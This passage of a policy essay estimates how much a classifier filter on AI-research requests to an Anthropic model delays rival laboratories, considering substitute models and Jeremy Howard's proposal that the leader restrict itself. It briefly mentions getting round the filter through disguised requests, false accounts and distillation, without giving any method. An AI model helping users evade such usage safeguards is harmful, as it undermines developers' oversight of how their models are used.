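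Both results assume that the gap lasts for the whole project. If the substitute instead catches up with the restricted model after three months, the laboratory will by then have done work that would have taken 5.58 months unassisted, compared with 6 months' worth if it had used the best model. It makes up the missing 0.42 months of work at double speed, so the total delay is about 0.21 months, or six days. If the laboratory had no substitute for those first three months, the delay would be about three weeks.

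The formula simplifies if the gap lasts throughout. For a project that would take *T* months with the best model,

delay = *T* × *p* × (*S*/*A* − 1).

The delay depends on *S* and *A* only through their ratio. A laboratory that loses a threefold speed-up and gets a 2.4-fold one from a substitute is delayed as long as one that goes from twofold to 1.6-fold, because the ratio is 1.25 in both cases. METR's wide uncertainty about the speed-up therefore matters less than it seems to, unless the laboratory has no substitute.

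| *S*/*A* | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (equally good substitute) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 months | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 1.25 | 0.3 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 2.0 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

These are delays to a 12-month project. They depend most on how good the substitute is and how soon it catches up, because a good enough substitute removes the delay no matter how much of the work the filter covers. Copying a model through distillation raises *A*, and disguising requests lowers *p*. If half the restricted work got past the classifier, *p* would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the first delay would fall from 27 days to 14.

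Nobody outside Anthropic has good evidence on *p*. The share of requests that the filter flags is a poor estimate of *p*, because one answer about a failing training cluster might save a week and another might save a minute. A team building its own training software would have a much higher *p* than a team that mostly studies data.

The calculation also assumes that the restricted work cannot overlap with the rest. If engineers could finish it during a long training run, the delay would be smaller, but if everyone else had to wait for it, one blocked task could hold up far more than its share of the work. Using Cotra's labour figures for *S* and *A* would overstate the delay. A laboratory whose labour gain fell from tenfold to fivefold would seem to lose 3.6 months of a 12-month project at *p* = 0.3. But under the square-root rule, halving labour slows algorithmic progress by only 29%, so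 the delay is about 1.5 months.

### How good the substitutes are

The nearest substitute for Fable 5 came from Anthropic. On 24 July 2026, 45 days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic published the system card for Opus 5 and described the model's AI research capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Opus 5 has no filter on frontier model development, so from that day any customer could get about the same help with AI research without triggering one.

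Those 45 days limit how much the original restriction could have slowed a laboratory. A laboratory would have lost about 22 days in the extreme case, where the filter covered all of its work and it had no other model, and about three days with the illustrative values of *A* and *p*. The filter probably delayed such a laboratory even less, because the US government's order kept everyone from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks of that period.

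Anthropic has since reopened the gap by putting the filter on stronger models, with Opus 5 as the fallback. If Anthropic keeps releasing stronger restricted models and the substitutes stay equally far behind, a laboratory never fully catches up. At a ratio of 1.25 and *p* = 0.3, it would lose about 27 days on every year-long project.

Rival companies' models may leave no gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models together topped Epoch's capabilities index in November. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon first at 68.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%. These indexes cover many kinds of work, so they don't show that the models are equally good at AI research. But if OpenAI's or Google's model is about as useful for a training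 cluster, and its developer does not filter the same requests, *A* is close to *S*. The user might be breaking a contract, but that matters less to a laboratory using false accounts than to a start-up with lawyers.

Open-weight models are weaker than frontier models, but access to them is harder to take away. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but excluded both from their frontier trend because better models were already available when these two were released. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, the highest-placed Chinese model among the leaders Vals AI listed in October, scored 55.2%.

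How much time a laboratory loses by using a model that is some months old depends on how fast the best models are improving. Suppose the best model's speed-up doubles over a year, which is roughly what METR's estimate implies if AI was adding little before October 2025. A substitute three months behind would then give *S*/*A* = 1.19, and at *p* = 0.3 a 12-month project would take three weeks longer. With a substitute six months behind, the ratio would be 1.41 and the delay about a month and a half.

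In TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles every three months, so a model six months behind the frontier would need about four times as much computing to reach the same result. The lag looks much smaller on TasteVal's other trend, the quality of final results, where that model would still achieve about three-quarters of what the best model does. Laboratories with few chips would suffer most from the lag, and one with plenty might hardly notice it.

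If research speeds up further, a restriction could become more effective. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, and Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly. If the best model's speed-up doubled every six months, a substitute only three months behind would slow a laboratory as much as one six months behind does in the slower case. But the substitute would still reach any level of ability three months after the restricted model, so the restriction can widen the gap between laboratories without delaying anyone's access to a given ability any longer.

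The measurements may also become less useful. METR's November update on public models is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A developer that wanted to know how much its filter achieved would do better to compare its own model directly with the best substitute on restricted tasks, such as repairing a training cluster. Nobody has published such a comparison.

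### Howard's argument that the leader should restrict itself

Jeremy Howard's proposal, quoted in Willison (2026), would bar the leading laboratory from using its own top model for frontier research but let everyone else use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, "by definition", not advance, and that the world would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He does not want to slow AI down himself, but argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should restrict its own staff first.

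The leader would still advance the frontier under this rule by using people and weaker models, but more slowly. The same illustrative numbers give a rough idea of the slowdown.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, meaning it would need six months at double speed to reach the leader's current position. Under Howard's rule, the leader uses a substitute for all its frontier research and works at a speed of 1.6, while the follower uses the top model and works at a speed of 2.

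| Policy | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Follower's lag after one year | Frontier progress in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 100% |
| Filter on others | 2 | 1.86 | 6.8 months | 100% |
| Howard's rule | 1.6 | 2 | 3.6 months | 80% |
| Both restricted | 1.6 | 1.86 | 4.4 months | 80% |

The last column shows progress relative to the year without restrictions. Over a year, the filter adds less than a month to the leader's advantage and leaves frontier progress unchanged. Howard's rule cuts frontier progress by a fifth. If the leader gave up all AI help, frontier progress would fall by half and the follower would catch up after exactly a year.

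One reply is that the follower may be careless. Anthropic justifies its filter by pointing to developers without equivalent safeguards, and Howard's rule would speed them up while slowing Anthropic down. A careful leader with a six-month lead can find out how a new model goes wrong, and publish what it learns, before a less careful company has a similar model. With a 3.6-month lead it would have less time to do this, and eventually the careless company would overtake it.

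The reply depends on the leader being the careful one. It also fits Anthropic's filter imperfectly, since the filter can hinder a company with excellent safeguards. A leader could address both concerns by limiting its own use of the model and giving access only to developers that pass a published safety standard. The frontier would then move more slowly, and the developers most able to catch up would be those with good safeguards.

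People can agree about all these numbers and still disagree about the policy. Someone who fears AI so advanced that no developer could control it would care most about how fast the most capable models improve, since it makes little difference who builds such a system first. A restriction on other people's use does nothing to reduce that danger. Someone who thinks a careful developer could manage such a system would care more about how soon careless developers follow, and the restriction helps a little with that.

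Howard's criticism gained force in November, when ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding alongside appeals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. Anthropic was calling for restraint while its own pace had doubled. The company answered that a laboratory that stopped alone would lose the lead, which is reasonable because OpenAI's model is level with Anthropic's. For the same reason, Howard's rule would need the agreement of every company that might rank first. It would also have to cover unreleased models, or the leader could comply by withholding its best model from the rankings while still using it in-house.

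### Which developers a filter would slow

OpenAI and Google, the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic, have their own models, as do the leading Chinese laboratories, so Anthropic's filter hardly affects them. Universities and small non-profits lose more, but few of them have the chips to train a frontier model.

That leaves a fairly small group of well-funded newcomers and state projects that own large clusters but have no strong model. Even they can run an open-weight model on a small part of the cluster. If the best such model trails by three to six months and the filter covers 30% of their work, they lose between three weeks and a month and a half on a year-long project. They lose no time if they can buy an unfiltered model as good as Claude from someone else.
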